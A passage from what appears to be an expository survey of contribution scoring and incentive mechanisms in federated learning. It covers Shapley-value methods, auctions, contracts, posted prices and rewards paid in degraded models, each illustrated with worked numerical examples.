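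FedOwen nevertheless did well in the experiment that tested the Banzhaf value, which had 100 simulated participants, ten of them training in each round. With the same number of evaluations as the other methods, FedOwen produced the most accurate final model in 28 of the 30 settings. KhademSohi and colleagues put the improvement at up to 23%. Compared with ordinary sampling of orders, the typical gain was about half a percentage point and the largest was 4.2 points. These results show how well the methods choose participants for training. A federation that pays its members also needs the sizes of the scores to be right, and the accuracy of the final model is weak evidence of that.

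#### Grouping similar participants

When there are hundreds of participants, the server can first group similar ones. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Heroes*, compress the updates, group those that point in similar directions, estimate a Shapley value for each group by sampling, and divide that value among the group's members. For the three hospitals, A and B would form one group worth 24 and C another worth 10, and splitting the 24 equally would give the exact Shapley values.

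Cheng and colleagues, two of whom work at the company FLock.io, report that the method took under fifteen seconds on a set of chest X-rays, while sampling orders took over five hours. Its ranking of participants had a correlation above 0.93 with the ranking by exact Shapley values. But this correlation doesn't show whether the amounts match, and the method does not split a group's value equally. It gives a participant whose update fits the server's validation data especially well up to 148 times the weight of an average participant. This may help keep rare and valuable participants, but it departs far from the axioms.

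### A comparison of the methods

Chen and colleagues compared the main methods on five public datasets, ranging from 958 finished games of tic-tac-toe to 568,630 credit card transactions. They divided each dataset among eight simulated participants, who trained a small neural network. In one arrangement, the participants had different amounts of the same kind of data. In the other, the mix of labels also differed, so one participant might have mostly fraudulent transactions and another mostly honest ones.

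Nobody knows the true contributions, so Chen and colleagues judged the scores indirectly. They removed participants one at a time, starting with the highest score, and measured the accuracy that the rest could reach. If the scores are good, accuracy should fall quickly.

Exact Shapley values did best overall. When participants' data differed only in quantity, leave-one-out was only slightly better than removing participants at random, because each one's data resembled the others', as with hospitals A and B. It did moderately well when their data differed in kind. Scoring each participant by its own model nearly matched the Shapley value when the data differed only in quantity, but fell behind when the data differed in kind. The least core was less effective than the Shapley value with the same amount of computation.

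All the shortcuts lost some accuracy. Sampling orders at random did little better than random removal when only the quantities differed, and balancing the positions recovered part of the loss. Round-by-round scoring and GTG-Shapley were both fairly poor at identifying the most important participants. They performed about equally, so most of the loss seems to come from rebuilding the models and little from GTG-Shapley's extra shortcuts.

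The removal test favors methods that identify hard-to-replace participants, but a fair payment should reflect more than that. In the three-hospital example, the Shapley ranking removes A first, and the utility falls only from 34 to 30. The leave-one-out ranking removes C first, and the utility falls to 24, so leave-one-out looks better. After the second removal, the Shapley ranking looks better because the utility is down to 10, compared with 20 for leave-one-out.

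Chen and colleagues also had one participant tamper with 30% of its data. Duplicating records or inventing random ones left Shapley scores roughly unchanged on average, while shuffling or flipping labels tended to lower them. Leave-one-out scores varied widely and often rose after tampering. Scores based on each participant's own model were the most robust, since they don't depend on the other participants.

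The Shapley value's main weakness was its running time. The exact calculation took 13 to 39 minutes on the four smaller datasets, even though the networks were tiny. Six more participants would have meant 64 times as many coalitions, and the researchers skipped the exact calculation when they repeated the test with 14 participants. The fastest methods included round-by-round scoring, leave-one-out and scoring each participant alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that no existing method is effective, robust and fast at once. All their datasets were tables with yes-or-no answers, so the ranking of methods could be different for images or text.

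### Scores that change when the data do not

A hospital would expect its score to change if its data changed, but not because the server switched to another way of combining the updates. Besides federated averaging, the server could use a rule that carries over momentum from earlier rounds, or one that guards against sabotage by taking the median of the updates or ignoring outliers.

Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, calculated round-by-round Shapley scores under eight such rules. They used four image datasets, three or five participants and 70 random seeds, for more than 20,000 training runs in total. They expressed each score as a share of the total reward, and in some cases switching rules changed a participant's share by half of that total. With a prize of €90,000, the choice between two reasonable server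 settings would then change one hospital's payment by €45,000, and each member would have a reason to argue for the rule that favoured it. Geimer and colleagues also found that when the datasets were almost equal in size, equal payments matched the sizes more closely than the scores did under any rule.

Pejo and colleagues found that GTG-Shapley scores were fairly stable across rules, but they compared the spread of scores over ten repeated runs, where swings in single runs can cancel out. The scores were also stable partly because they hardly distinguished between participants. In one test, five participants trained on images with increasingly corrupted labels. The first had clean labels and received 20.3% of the credit on average. The fifth had completely random labels and received 18.9%. The fourth, with three quarters of its labels reassigned at random, received the most, 21.8%. The scores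 varied by 2.5 to 5.7 percentage points between runs, enough to hide these differences. A federation that paid participants by these scores would split the money almost equally, with some random variation.

One remedy is to average the scores from many training runs. *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) has the server pick one of five aggregation rules at random in every round, and repeats the whole training 30 times. The scores varied at least four times less between these runs than between eight runs that each used one fixed rule. They also came closer to each participant's share of the data in 85% of 324 scenarios, although the typical improvement was only about a tenth. Geimer and colleagues think a small group of well-equipped institutions can manage 30 complete training runs. Their comparison also treats dataset size as the true contribution, which is odd because the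 federation could simply count records if size were the right measure, and the Shapley value is supposed to help when it isn't.

### Participants with different information about the same people

So far the participants have held the same kind of records about different people. In *vertical* federated learning, they hold different information about the same people, for example when a bank has its customers' payment histories and a telephone company has their call records. *A Survey on Contribution Evaluation in Vertical Federated Learning* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the task party, which has the answers that the model should learn to predict, from the data parties, which only supply extra information. The Shapley value applies here too, either to whole parties or to single features such as income, but a coalition without the task party has nothing to predict. Suppose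 the bank is the task party and reaches a utility of 20 alone and 30 with the telephone company. The telephone company adds 10 if it joins second and nothing if it joins first, so its Shapley value is 5 and the bank's is 25. After training, the model still needs the telephone company's information for every new prediction, and a federation could pay the company separately for supplying it.

### What the model is supposed to be good at

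Nearly all of this research uses accuracy or a close relative as the utility. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, asked whether participants that improve a model's accuracy also improve its other qualities. The experiments covered census records, images and film reviews, with 4 or 20 simulated participants. Besides accuracy, Pejo scored each participant with GTG-Shapley on three further utilities:

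- fairness, meaning that the model gives a certain answer equally often for two groups, such as men and women (Pejo left this out for the film reviews)
- reliability, meaning that its answers stay the same when someone adds random noise to the input
- resilience, meaning that it withstands small changes that an attacker has designed to fool it

With 20 participants, the ranking by accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the other rankings, and every correlation was below 0.1 in size. With four participants, eleven of the sixteen correlations exceeded 0.1 in size, reaching up to 0.39. Most of those eleven were negative, so participants that ranked higher on accuracy tended to rank lower on the other quality. The rankings by the two kinds of robustness were positively correlated, with correlations above 0.5 in the four-participant test where the participants' data differed.

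Some of this independence may come from noise. Pejo notes that most of the scores varied a lot, and noise can make two sets of scores look unrelated even when the underlying contributions are related. But the result is plausible, because a hospital with many ordinary scans can raise accuracy a great deal without making the model fairer to a group of patients it rarely sees.

Additivity makes it easy to combine the goals, but how the hospitals combine them can change the payments a lot. Suppose hospitals A, B and C also measure robustness and get Shapley values of 2, 8 and 20 for it. C has the lowest score for accuracy and would receive 29% of the money if they paid by accuracy alone, but it would receive 47%, the largest share, if they added the two scores. The hospitals would have to agree on a utility before training starts, and each could probably guess which one would suit it best.

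## Paying participants in money

Even with perfect contribution scores, a server has to decide how much to pay each participant. If the three hospitals sell their joint model for €340,000, they can divide the revenue in proportion to their Shapley values. With values of 12, 12 and 10, A and B get €120,000 each and C gets €100,000. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes proposed markets that sell trained models and share the income among the data owners in this way.

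### What a fair split does to effort

The Shapley value divides the gains from data that participants have already collected. Its axioms don't cover incentives to collect more, and a split that is fair after the fact can give a hospital too little or too much reason to do so.

Suppose A could label another set of scans for €15,000. If the scans are useful only in combination with both B's and C's, they might add three points to the full group's utility and nothing to any smaller coalition's. Revenue would rise by €30,000, but the Shapley value splits a gain equally among the three hospitals when it needs all of them. A would get €10,000, less than the labelling would cost, so it would leave the scans unlabelled.

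Now suppose the new scans look like B's. They add three points when A is alone or with C, but only one when B is also there. A's Shapley value rises from 12 to 14 and B's falls from 12 to 11. Labelling the scans costs A €15,000 and earns it €20,000, so A labels them, although total revenue rises by only €10,000. The other €10,000 of A's gain comes out of B's share.

### The team problem

The difficulty is greater when nobody can tell who did what. Bengt Holmstrom proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that if only a team's total output is visible, no rule that divides exactly that output among the members gives every member a full incentive to contribute.

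Suppose ten identical participants split the revenue equally. Each batch of scans adds €10,500 to the revenue. A participant's first batch costs it €1,000, its second €2,000 and so on, because the easy scans run out. The group does best if everyone collects ten batches, since an eleventh would cost more than it brings in. But each participant keeps only a tenth of what it adds, or €1,050 a batch, so it stops after one.

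| | Batches each | Total revenue | Cost to each | Net gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 10 | €1,050,000 | €55,000 | €50,000 |
| Equal split, each acts selfishly | 1 | €105,000 | €1,000 | €9,500 |

If n participants split the revenue equally, each one stops when the next batch would cost more than 1/n of its value. Unequal shares or a more complex formula cannot solve this, as Border (2004) explains in *Moral hazard in teams*. Suppose there are ten participants and the revenue falls €1,000 short. Any of them might have slacked, and near the best level of effort, slacking by that much saves the slacker about €1,000. To deter all ten, the rule has to cut everyone's pay by about €1,000, or €10,000 in total. But if the rule always pays out exactly the revenue, it can cut only €1,000 in total.

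The solution is to stop requiring that payments add up to the revenue. In Border's example, each member gets a bonus if the team reaches its target and nothing otherwise. Here each participant could get €100,000 if revenue reaches €1,050,000. A participant that skips its tenth batch would then save €10,000 but lose €100,000. The rule leaves €50,000 undistributed even when the team reaches the target, and one unlucky training run would cost all ten participants their pay. It also has a second equilibrium in which nobody collects any data, because no participant could reach the target alone.

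After a near miss, the ten would also want to scrap the rule and share the money. Someone outside the team therefore has to hold the money, which Holmstrom sees as a new role for the principal (the owner or sponsor). A sponsor can also use a gentler rule, such as paying every participant €10,500 for each batch the group collects beyond the ninetieth. At 100 batches, the payments equal the revenue. At 99 batches, each participant gets €10,500 less and the sponsor keeps €94,500. A sponsor that profits from a shortfall should probably not also run the server.

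The theorem does not apply if the server can see each participant's output. The server could then pay participants €10,500 for each batch they supplied, which in this example would use up the revenue exactly. If secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the updates, the situation is much closer to Holmstrom's case.

### Auctions

When a company trains a model on people's phones, it pays them with its own money, so it doesn't have to balance payments among the participants. But it doesn't know what taking part costs each phone's owner, and the owners have a reason to exaggerate.

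In a reverse auction, the sellers name their prices and the buyer takes the cheapest. Suppose three data owners ask for €2, €3 and €5, and the server needs two. It accepts the two lowest bids and pays both winners €5, the lowest losing bid. Paying each winner its own bid might not save money, because the first owner would then try to guess the others' bids and ask for €4.90.

Under the €5 rule, an owner does best by bidding its true cost, whatever the others bid, because a winner's bid doesn't affect its own pay. The owner with a cost of €3 gets €5 whether it bids €1 or €4.90. If it bids more than €5, it loses the job and a profit of €2. The owner with a cost of €5 could win by bidding less than €3, but it would receive €3 and lose €2. The server doesn't need to know anyone's costs, though it pays €10 for work that cost €5. The owners can still defeat the rule by colluding. If the third owner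 agrees to bid €9, the winners receive €18 and the three can share the extra €8.

The economist Roger Myerson's payment rule extends this to servers that buy different amounts from different participants. Each participant receives its declared cost for the amount it sells, plus the sum of the amounts the server would still have bought from it at every higher declared cost. The owner who asked for €2 receives €2 plus €3, since the server would have accepted any bid up to €5. The rule works only if declaring a higher cost never increases the amount sold. *JSAM* (2026) derives the same condition for a server that buys privacy: participants who declare a higher cost of losing privacy must not give up more of it.

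In *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025) prove that Myerson's payments are the smallest that keep sellers honest about their costs and never leave them with a loss. Paying by contribution score does not keep sellers honest. In a simulated market with one buyer and three sellers, a seller with a true cost of 5 did best by declaring 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments. The buyer takes less data from a seller that declares a higher cost, and adjusts how much it takes from the others. Under leave-one-out payments, the exaggerating seller gets credit for value that the others' data now supply.

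These results assume that everyone knows what the data are worth to the buyer. Fan and colleagues also prove that if buyers' valuations are private too, no payment rule can always produce the most efficient trade while giving everyone a reason to report truthfully, leaving nobody worse off and needing no outside money. This is a problem for hospitals, which are buyers as well as suppliers.

#### Paying for quality

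An auction on price alone attracts cheap, low-quality data. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026) multiply each seller's price by V, a measure of how noisy the seller's data are, to get a price per unit of information.

| Seller | Price per record | Noise V | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €2 | 9 | 18 |
| Y | €6 | 2 | 12 |
| Z | €5 | 4 | 20 |

Y wins with the lowest score. The buyer divides the runner-up's score by Y's noise to get the price it pays Y, €9 per record. It then buys the number of records that best balances price against error. If everyone knows the noise figures, each seller does best by bidding its true cost, whatever the others do.

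Suppose the buyer orders 1,000 records, so Y receives €9,000 and has costs of €6,000. If only Y knows its own noise, it can claim a V of 1. The formulas then double the price to €18 and halve the order to 500, because better data should give the same precision with fewer records. Y still receives €9,000, but its costs fall to €3,000.

Hu and colleagues therefore add a lenient statistical test. The buyer estimates the noise from the delivered records and voids the contract if the seller's quality claim fails the test. Whatever the others report, each seller then does approximately best with a nearly honest report that slightly understates its quality and adds a small markup to its price. Both distortions approach zero as orders grow. But the test requires the records, which a federated server never receives.

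Federated auctions have to use other signals. *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) describes two early designs. In FMore, the server publishes a formula that combines resources such as data size, computing power and bandwidth into one score, and accepts the best-scoring bids. This cut the number of training rounds by 51.3% on average. FAIR estimates each participant's quality from their earlier work. In simulations, it produced more accurate models than a simpler selection rule when 20% to 80% of the data had wrong labels.

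#### Staying within a budget

A server with €8 to spend can't pay two winners €5 each. The computer scientist Yaron Singer published auctions for buyers with fixed budgets in 2010, and *CARE* (2025) designs payment schemes for federated learning with such buyers. In a simple version, the server accepts as many of the lowest bids as it can, provided that none exceeds the budget divided by the number of winners. It pays each winner that equal share or the lowest losing bid, whichever is less. With bids of €2, €3 and €5, it accepts the first two and pays each bidder €4. Honest bidding is still best, since no winner can raise its pay by changing its bid. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) also caps each seller's pay at an equal share of the budget, but reduces it according to how the seller's data score on a test of honesty.

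### Menus of contracts

A server can publish a menu of offers and let each participant choose one, instead of collecting bids. Suppose each scan costs some participants €1 and others €2, and the server can't tell them apart.

| Offer | Scans | Payment | Profit at €1 per scan | Profit at €2 per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | €1,400 | €400 | −€600 |
| Small | 400 | €800 | €400 | €0 |

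Participants with high costs choose the small offer. Those with low costs do equally well with either, so adding one cent to the large offer makes them choose it. *Incentivized Federated Learning and Unlearning* (2023) states the two conditions behind such menus: no participant loses money on the offer meant for it, and none prefers an offer meant for another. *Stochastic Coded Federated Learning* (2022) gives a formula for the best payments. The server pays the type with the highest costs exactly its cost, and each other type just enough that it doesn't prefer the next smaller offer.

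The server pays each cheap participant €400 more than the €1,000 it would pay if it could recognise them. It can reduce this extra payment by making the small offer less attractive. If the small offer were 200 scans for €400, the large offer would need to pay only €1,200, but the server would get half as many scans from each expensive participant.

To design the menu, the server has to know which costs are possible and roughly how common each one is. It also has to check that participants deliver, but it cannot count their scans. *A Contract Theory based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2021) addresses this with a registration fee that participants forfeit if they earn no reward. *Carpe Diem* (2025) pays more to participants that put in more effort and join early, and the server can at least see when they join.

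### Posted prices

A server can also announce a price and let participants decide how much work to do. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and takes the followers' likely responses into account.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation*, let each participant choose the probability q that it takes part in a round. Taking part costs it c × q², and the server pays P × q. Leaving aside any value it puts on the model, the participant earns most at:

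q = P / 2c

At a price of €10, a participant with c = €10 takes part in half of the rounds and one with c = €20 in a quarter. The server gives more weight to updates from participants that take part less often, which keeps the model from favouring the data of those with low costs. But the heavier weighting also makes training noisier. For both to take part in half of the rounds, the server has to offer the second participant €20, so participants with higher costs can get higher prices. Participants that value the model for their own use may get less, or even pay to join.

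Luo and colleagues tested the method on a hardware prototype with images of handwritten digits. Training reached the target accuracy in 69% less time than with one price for everyone and the same budget. The server can easily verify that an update arrived, but to set individual prices it has to know every participant's costs, which auctions are meant to reveal. *Degree of Staleness-Aware Data Updating in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of game to get fresh data. The server announces a payment and how much old data participants should keep, and each participant decides how much new data to add. The server can't observe that amount directly, although it can observe who takes part.

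### Quotas with reimbursement

The schemes described so far let each participant choose how much to contribute. To remedy wasteful equilibria, Procaccia and colleagues propose a planner that sets the amounts itself. The planner knows each participant's cost per label but not what the participant's data look like, so participants could lie about their data to get a smaller quota.

The participants report how common different kinds of cases are in their data, and the planner uses a linear program to find how many labels each should contribute at the lowest total cost. The requirement is that, for any two candidate models that differ enough to matter to some participant, the pooled data is likely to include a case on which they disagree. Suppose two models disagree only on Alice's rare kind of case, which makes up 2% of her cases and 98% of Bob's. As before, 95% confidence of including such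 a case takes 149 labels from Alice, but only one from Bob. The planner needs only these percentages, so participants don't have to share their records with it.

Finding the cheapest quotas exactly is computationally intractable in general, and the linear program's quotas require more data than necessary. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, they totaled 1.67 to 4.24 times the smallest sufficient amount with 5 to 50 candidate models.

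Each participant then receives the cost of its quota, plus or minus a constant. The payment cancels the cost of labelling, so the participant cares only whether the joint model meets its accuracy target. Reporting honestly guarantees that it will, so a participant can't gain by lying about its data, whatever the others report. Economists call this stronger kind of truthfulness *strategy-proofness*. If the planner paid double the cost, participants would try to get larger quotas, and if it paid half, they would try to get smaller ones.

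Procaccia and colleagues prove that this is essentially the only strategy-proof payment of its kind. The proof covers the case of two participants, an approximate method of setting quotas, and payments that a participant's own report affects only through the quotas. More elaborate payments might also be strategy-proof.

The planner needs money, but it can recover some by making the constants negative, which turns them into entry fees. A hospital that would have spent €50,000 reaching its target alone would pay a fee of up to €50,000. But the fee cannot depend on the hospital's own report, so the fees may not cover the quotas.

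The scheme also assumes that participants fill their quotas, which Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge is hard to check without the raw data. The generous quotas make cheating more attractive, because if the group collects four times as much data as it needs, one participant can often keep its reimbursement, label nothing and still get a model that meets its target.

### Proposals for language-model data

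Developers of language models also need data from owners whose costs they don't know, such as publishers and archives. *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) proposes an auction for buying this data. The buyer gives each dataset a quality score between 0 and 1, the average of its scores for cleanliness, diversity, novelty and labelling with metadata, and estimates how much the dataset would improve the model. It then divides each seller's declared cost by the product of these two numbers and buys from the sellers with the lowest results until the budget runs out.

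Suppose publisher P asks for €40,000, with a quality of 0.8 and an estimated improvement of 0.5. Publisher Q asks for €30,000, with a quality of 0.5 and an estimated improvement of 0.2. Dividing each price by the product of quality and improvement gives 100,000 for P and 300,000 for Q. The buyer turns to P first because its result is lower, even though P asks for more money.

Each winner receives the highest price they could have asked for and still won. The total can exceed the budget, contrary to what Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues state, because their rule compares the budget with the declared costs instead of the payments. If the budget is €10 and two equally good sellers ask for €3 and €4, both win. The first could have asked for €6 and the second for €7, so the buyer owes them €13.

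For buyers with little cash, the same paper proposes *marginal utility tokens*, which give sellers a share of the model's future revenue or rights to use the model. (Some open training projects already pay contributors in tradable tokens.) Each share is proportional to quality times estimated improvement, so P would get 80% and Q 20%. The proof that nobody loses by joining shows only that every share is positive. It doesn't account for the cost of supplying the data. For example, if the model earned €100,000, Q would receive €20,000 for data that cost it €30,000. A third scheme mixes cash with tokens.

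The claim that sellers report honestly assumes they cannot manipulate the quality and improvement scores. According to the abstract, the auction attracts much more useful data than simpler schemes with the same budget, but the paper reports no experiment and calls for real-world pilots. Fan and colleagues simulated a developer choosing a mixture of pre-training data from several sellers, with randomly drawn market parameters and no real sellers.

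## Paying participants with better or worse models

Auctions, contracts and posted prices all need someone to fund the payments. Hospitals that train a model for their own use often have no such sponsor, but they all want a good model, so the server can reward a larger contribution with a better version of it. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons for not using money. A hospital mainly wants better predictions for its future patients, there may be no revenue to share, and if participants have to pay to join, they will argue about the amount and some that hold valuable data won't be able to afford it. *Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2022) also replaces payments with model performance.

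Since a full copy for one hospital takes nothing away from the others, the server withholds quality only to make contributing worthwhile.

### How to make a worse copy

The server can give a participant a less accurate model by training their copy on only part of the data. Leaving out a little data barely lowers accuracy, because accuracy rises more and more slowly as data accumulate. In the running example of ten participants, 46,416 data points give 92.1% accuracy and half as many give 90.8%. To lower accuracy to 85.7%, the server would have to leave out nine tenths of the data.

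Training a separate model for every participant also takes a lot of compute. Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan (2023), in *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning*, suggest approximating this by stopping early. If training takes 100 rounds and a participant has earned 90% of the data, the server gives it the model from round 90.

The server can also add random noise to the finished parameters or to the data before training. Or it can withhold part of the combined update in each round, for example by setting some of its values to zero, so that participants end up with different models. Some schemes that score participants by the direction of their updates reward them this way.

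### Accuracy shaping

Free-riding pays under ordinary federated averaging because participants get the benefit of everyone else's data whatever they contribute. Karimireddy and colleagues make that benefit conditional with a method they call *accuracy shaping*. It assumes that the server knows what a data point costs each participant. The rule has three parts:

1. A participant that contributes up to m*, the amount it would have collected alone, gets a model as good as its own data would produce.
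2. Above m*, each extra data point improves its copy by slightly more than the point costs.
3. When its copy has caught up with the model trained on everybody's data, the participant simply gets that model.

In the middle part, a participant that contributes m points gets:

accuracy = a(m*) + (c + ε) × (m − m*)

Here c is the cost of a data point and ε is a tiny bonus. In the running example, c is 0.00001 and m* is 4,642. The table shows one participant's choices when each of the other nine contributes 12,107 points.

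| Points contributed | Accuracy of its copy | Cost, in percentage points | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 80.9% | 2.0 | 78.9 |
| 4,642 | 85.7% | 4.6 | 81.1 |
| 8,000 | 89.1% | 8.0 | 81.1 |
| 12,107 | 93.2% | 12.1 | 81.1 |
| 20,000 | 93.2% | 20.0 | 73.2 |

A participant working alone would stop at 4,642 points, because each point after that improves its model by less than the point costs. The rule makes up the difference with accuracy gained from the other participants' data. Without the bonus, the participant would be indifferent between contributing 4,642 points and 12,107. If the bonus per point, ε, is 1% of the cost per point, c, contributing 12,107 points leaves it about 0.07 percentage points better off than stopping at 4,642.

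In the only Nash equilibrium, each of the ten participants contributes about 12,100 data points, for a total of about 121,000, and the model reaches 93.2% accuracy. Everyone receives this model, because the threat of a degraded copy is enough to make them contribute. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no other rule of this kind can collect more data if participants are free to leave, because each participant's payoff is already down to the 0.811 it would get alone.

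All the surplus therefore goes into the model. If a percentage point is worth €10,000 to a participant and a scan costs €10, each participant spends about €75,000 more on scans than it would alone and gets a model worth about €75,000 more to it. Karimireddy and colleagues say the benefit goes to the model's end users.

The participants would prefer the free-riding they started with, which gave them an average payoff of 85.3. They would do best with 21,544 points in total, which would give them an average payoff of 88.5. Accuracy shaping gets them to collect about 99,500 extra scans, which cost them about €995,000 and are worth about €249,000 to them. The extra scans are worthwhile only if patients or the public value the last 2.5 percentage points of accuracy at another €750,000. The rule therefore suits a government that wants as much data as possible, like the one in Karimireddy and colleagues'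 example of self-driving cars, better than a club of hospitals.

Accuracy shaping can also make projects possible that are too expensive for anyone to start alone. Ten selfish participants, with slightly different costs of about 0.005 per data point, collected nothing on their own. With accuracy shaping, they can collect about 1,580 points in total and reach 79% accuracy, although the cost of collecting the data uses up the entire benefit. Collecting nothing remains an equilibrium, because if nobody contributes, there is no pooled data to offer as a reward. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the platform prevent this by committing to collect some data itself.

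A participant with half the usual cost has to contribute 7,368 points before it benefits from anyone else's data, and then earns half as much accuracy per point. Its payoff is still 83.9, the same as it would get alone and higher than the others' 81.1, so participants have a reason to find cheaper ways of collecting data.

### When the server does not know the costs

The bonus is so small that the scheme fails if the server's cost estimate is even modestly too low. Suppose the server uses a cost of €10 per scan, but one hospital's true cost is €12. Each scan beyond m* then earns the hospital accuracy worth €10 but costs it €12, so it contributes about 4,100 scans instead of 12,100 and gets a copy of the model with 85.1% accuracy. Overestimating the cost does less damage. If the server uses €12 and the true cost is €10, the hospital contributes about 10,800 scans and keeps a small profit.

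Karimireddy and colleagues also analyse a server that knows only that each participant's cost is either low or high, and how likely each is. Suppose each of the ten participants is equally likely to have a cost of 0.00001 or 0.00002 per data point, and five turn out to have each cost. If the server knew each participant's cost, the high-cost participants would contribute about 7,760 points each and receive the full model. But if the server relied on participants to report their costs, the low-cost ones would claim to be high-cost so that they could contribute 7,760 points instead of 11,900.

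To prevent this, the server makes the smaller deal unattractive by degrading the model that comes with it. Participants with high costs contribute about 3,620 points each and get a copy with 84.7% accuracy, while those with low costs contribute about 11,640 each and get the full model, with 92.7% accuracy. So when costs are private, the server gives degraded copies to participants that have done nothing wrong.

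*FACT or Fiction* (2024) has participants report their costs and adds a truthfulness test, which a participant wins if its reported cost falls between those of two others. The paper proves that each participant does best to report its true cost and use as much data as it would alone. The chance of winning depends on how true costs are distributed, so the guarantee appears to need the others to be honest too. The scheme ends free-riding but doesn't get participants to collect more data than they would alone, so the ten in the running example would have 46,416 points in total, compared with 121,000 under accuracy shaping.

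### Rewards based on the Shapley value

Accuracy shaping treats all data points as equally useful. Sim and colleagues instead start from what each participant's data add to the others', as measured by the Shapley value φ. The participant with the largest Shapley value gets the full model, and the others get copies whose utility is:

reward(i) = (φ(i) / largest φ)^ρ × v(full group)

The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the rewards differ. Hospitals A, B and C had Shapley values of 12, 12 and 10 and a joint utility of 34, measured in percentage points of accuracy above 50%. A and B get the full model whatever ρ is. C gets a copy with a utility of 28.3 (78.3% accuracy) at ρ = 1, 31.0 at ρ = 0.5 and the full 34 at ρ = 0.

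#### Fairness and stability

Sim and colleagues keep two of Shapley's axioms: useless data earn a worthless model, and equally useful data earn equal models. They add two conditions:

- If one participant's data help every coalition at least as much as another's, and help some coalition more, it gets a strictly better model.
- If a participant's data become more useful to some coalition while nothing else changes, it gets a better model than before, unless it already has the best one available.

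The reward formula meets all four conditions for any ρ above 0. At ρ = 0, even a participant with useless data gets the full model.

Individual rationality is harder to guarantee. In Sim and colleagues' example, two participants' data are worth 7 and 5 alone and 8 together, so their Shapley values are 5 and 3. At ρ = 1, the weaker participant gets a model worth 4.8, less than the 5 it would get alone. At ρ = 0.9, it gets a model worth about 5.05, so it does better by collaborating.

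The last condition, *stability*, requires that no group could leave and train a model that is better for all its members. In the hospital example, C would rather work with B alone, since together they could reach 30, while C gets 28.3 under the current arrangement. But B already has the full model and has no reason to leave, so the arrangement is stable at ρ = 1.

The collaboration can become unstable if A labels more scans. In the earlier case where A's new scans resemble B's, they raise the joint utility to 35 and change the Shapley values to 14, 11 and 10. At ρ = 1, B's reward drops from 34 to 27.5 and C's from 28.3 to 25. B and C could reach 30 together without A, so both would want to leave. The server would have to lower ρ to about 0.64 to keep them. The fairness conditions protect A's reward for its extra work, but they don't stop that work from making the other hospitals' copies of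 the model worse.

#### Using noise to set the quality

Sim and colleagues don't use accuracy as the utility, because hospitals that care about different patients may never agree on a test set. They use *information gain*, which is how much the data reduce the uncertainty about the model's parameters. The server then makes each participant's copy as follows:

1. It collects everyone's data and calculates the reward each participant has earned.
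2. It leaves the participant's own records alone and adds random noise to the outcomes in everyone else's records, such as the measured progress of a disease.
3. It adjusts the amount of noise until a model trained on the mixture has exactly the intended information gain.

A participant gets the full model if no noise is added, and the model its own data would have produced if the noise is unlimited. The model it receives already uses all the information in its own data, so training it further on those data won't improve it.

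To do this, the server must hold the raw records, which rules out ordinary federated learning. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) restates the fairness conditions for participants that share only sufficient statistics, summaries that contain everything the model needs from the data.

Sim and colleagues tested the scheme with three participants on artificial data, the records of 442 diabetes patients and California house prices. They also tested it with ten participants on a larger artificial dataset. In the first test, one participant's data covered the whole range of an important variable and the other two each covered half. The information gains at ρ = 1 were about 94.6 for the first participant and 80.0 and 84.2 for the others.

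Participants usually got better predictions than they could have made alone, but in some tests the predictions were worse about 15% of the time. Information gain is only a stand-in for accuracy. With ten participants and ρ = 0.5, most of the copies predicted almost as well as the full model, because a fraction of the data was enough. If participants notice this, the difference in rewards gives them little reason to contribute more.

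### Ratios instead of differences

*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) measures a participant's contribution by the proportion by which it improves a coalition's model. Raising accuracy from 10% to 20% is a 100% improvement, while raising it from 90% to 92% is an improvement of about 2%. The first earns 45 times as much credit as the second, compared with five times as much under the ordinary Shapley value. The ratio rule ignores what a participant achieves alone, because calculating that improvement would require dividing by zero. The rest of the formula, including ρ, is unchanged.

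For the three hospitals, adding C's data improves A's or B's model by 50% and the joint model of A and B by 42%. Adding A's data improves B's model by 20%, C's by 200% and the joint model of B and C by 13%. Averaged over all the orders in which the hospitals can join, the improvement is 0.411 each for A and B and 0.306 for C. C's copy is then worth 25.3 at ρ = 1 and 29.3 at ρ = 0.5, less than under the original rule.

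Filter and colleagues expect ratios to help small participants and reduce the credit for overlapping data, but in this example ratios do the opposite. A and B have overlapping data, and they gain because C's model is so weak that adding either of them triples its value. The paper's own comparison calculates the value of seven hypothetical participants' data from a formula, without training any models. There, the lowest-ranked participants did better under the ratio rule at intermediate values of ρ.

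Ratios also depend on where the scale starts. If the hospitals measured value by plain accuracy instead of accuracy above 50%, C would have the highest ratio-based score and receive the full 84% model, while A and B would get copies with about 74% accuracy. The ordinary Shapley value would rank the hospitals the same way on both scales.

Filter and colleagues prove that their rule also meets slightly weakened versions of the fairness conditions. When the reward is money, Shapley's axioms allow only one rule, but these conditions allow many. The members of a federation therefore have to choose among rules that all count as fair but give C quite different models.

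### RealFM

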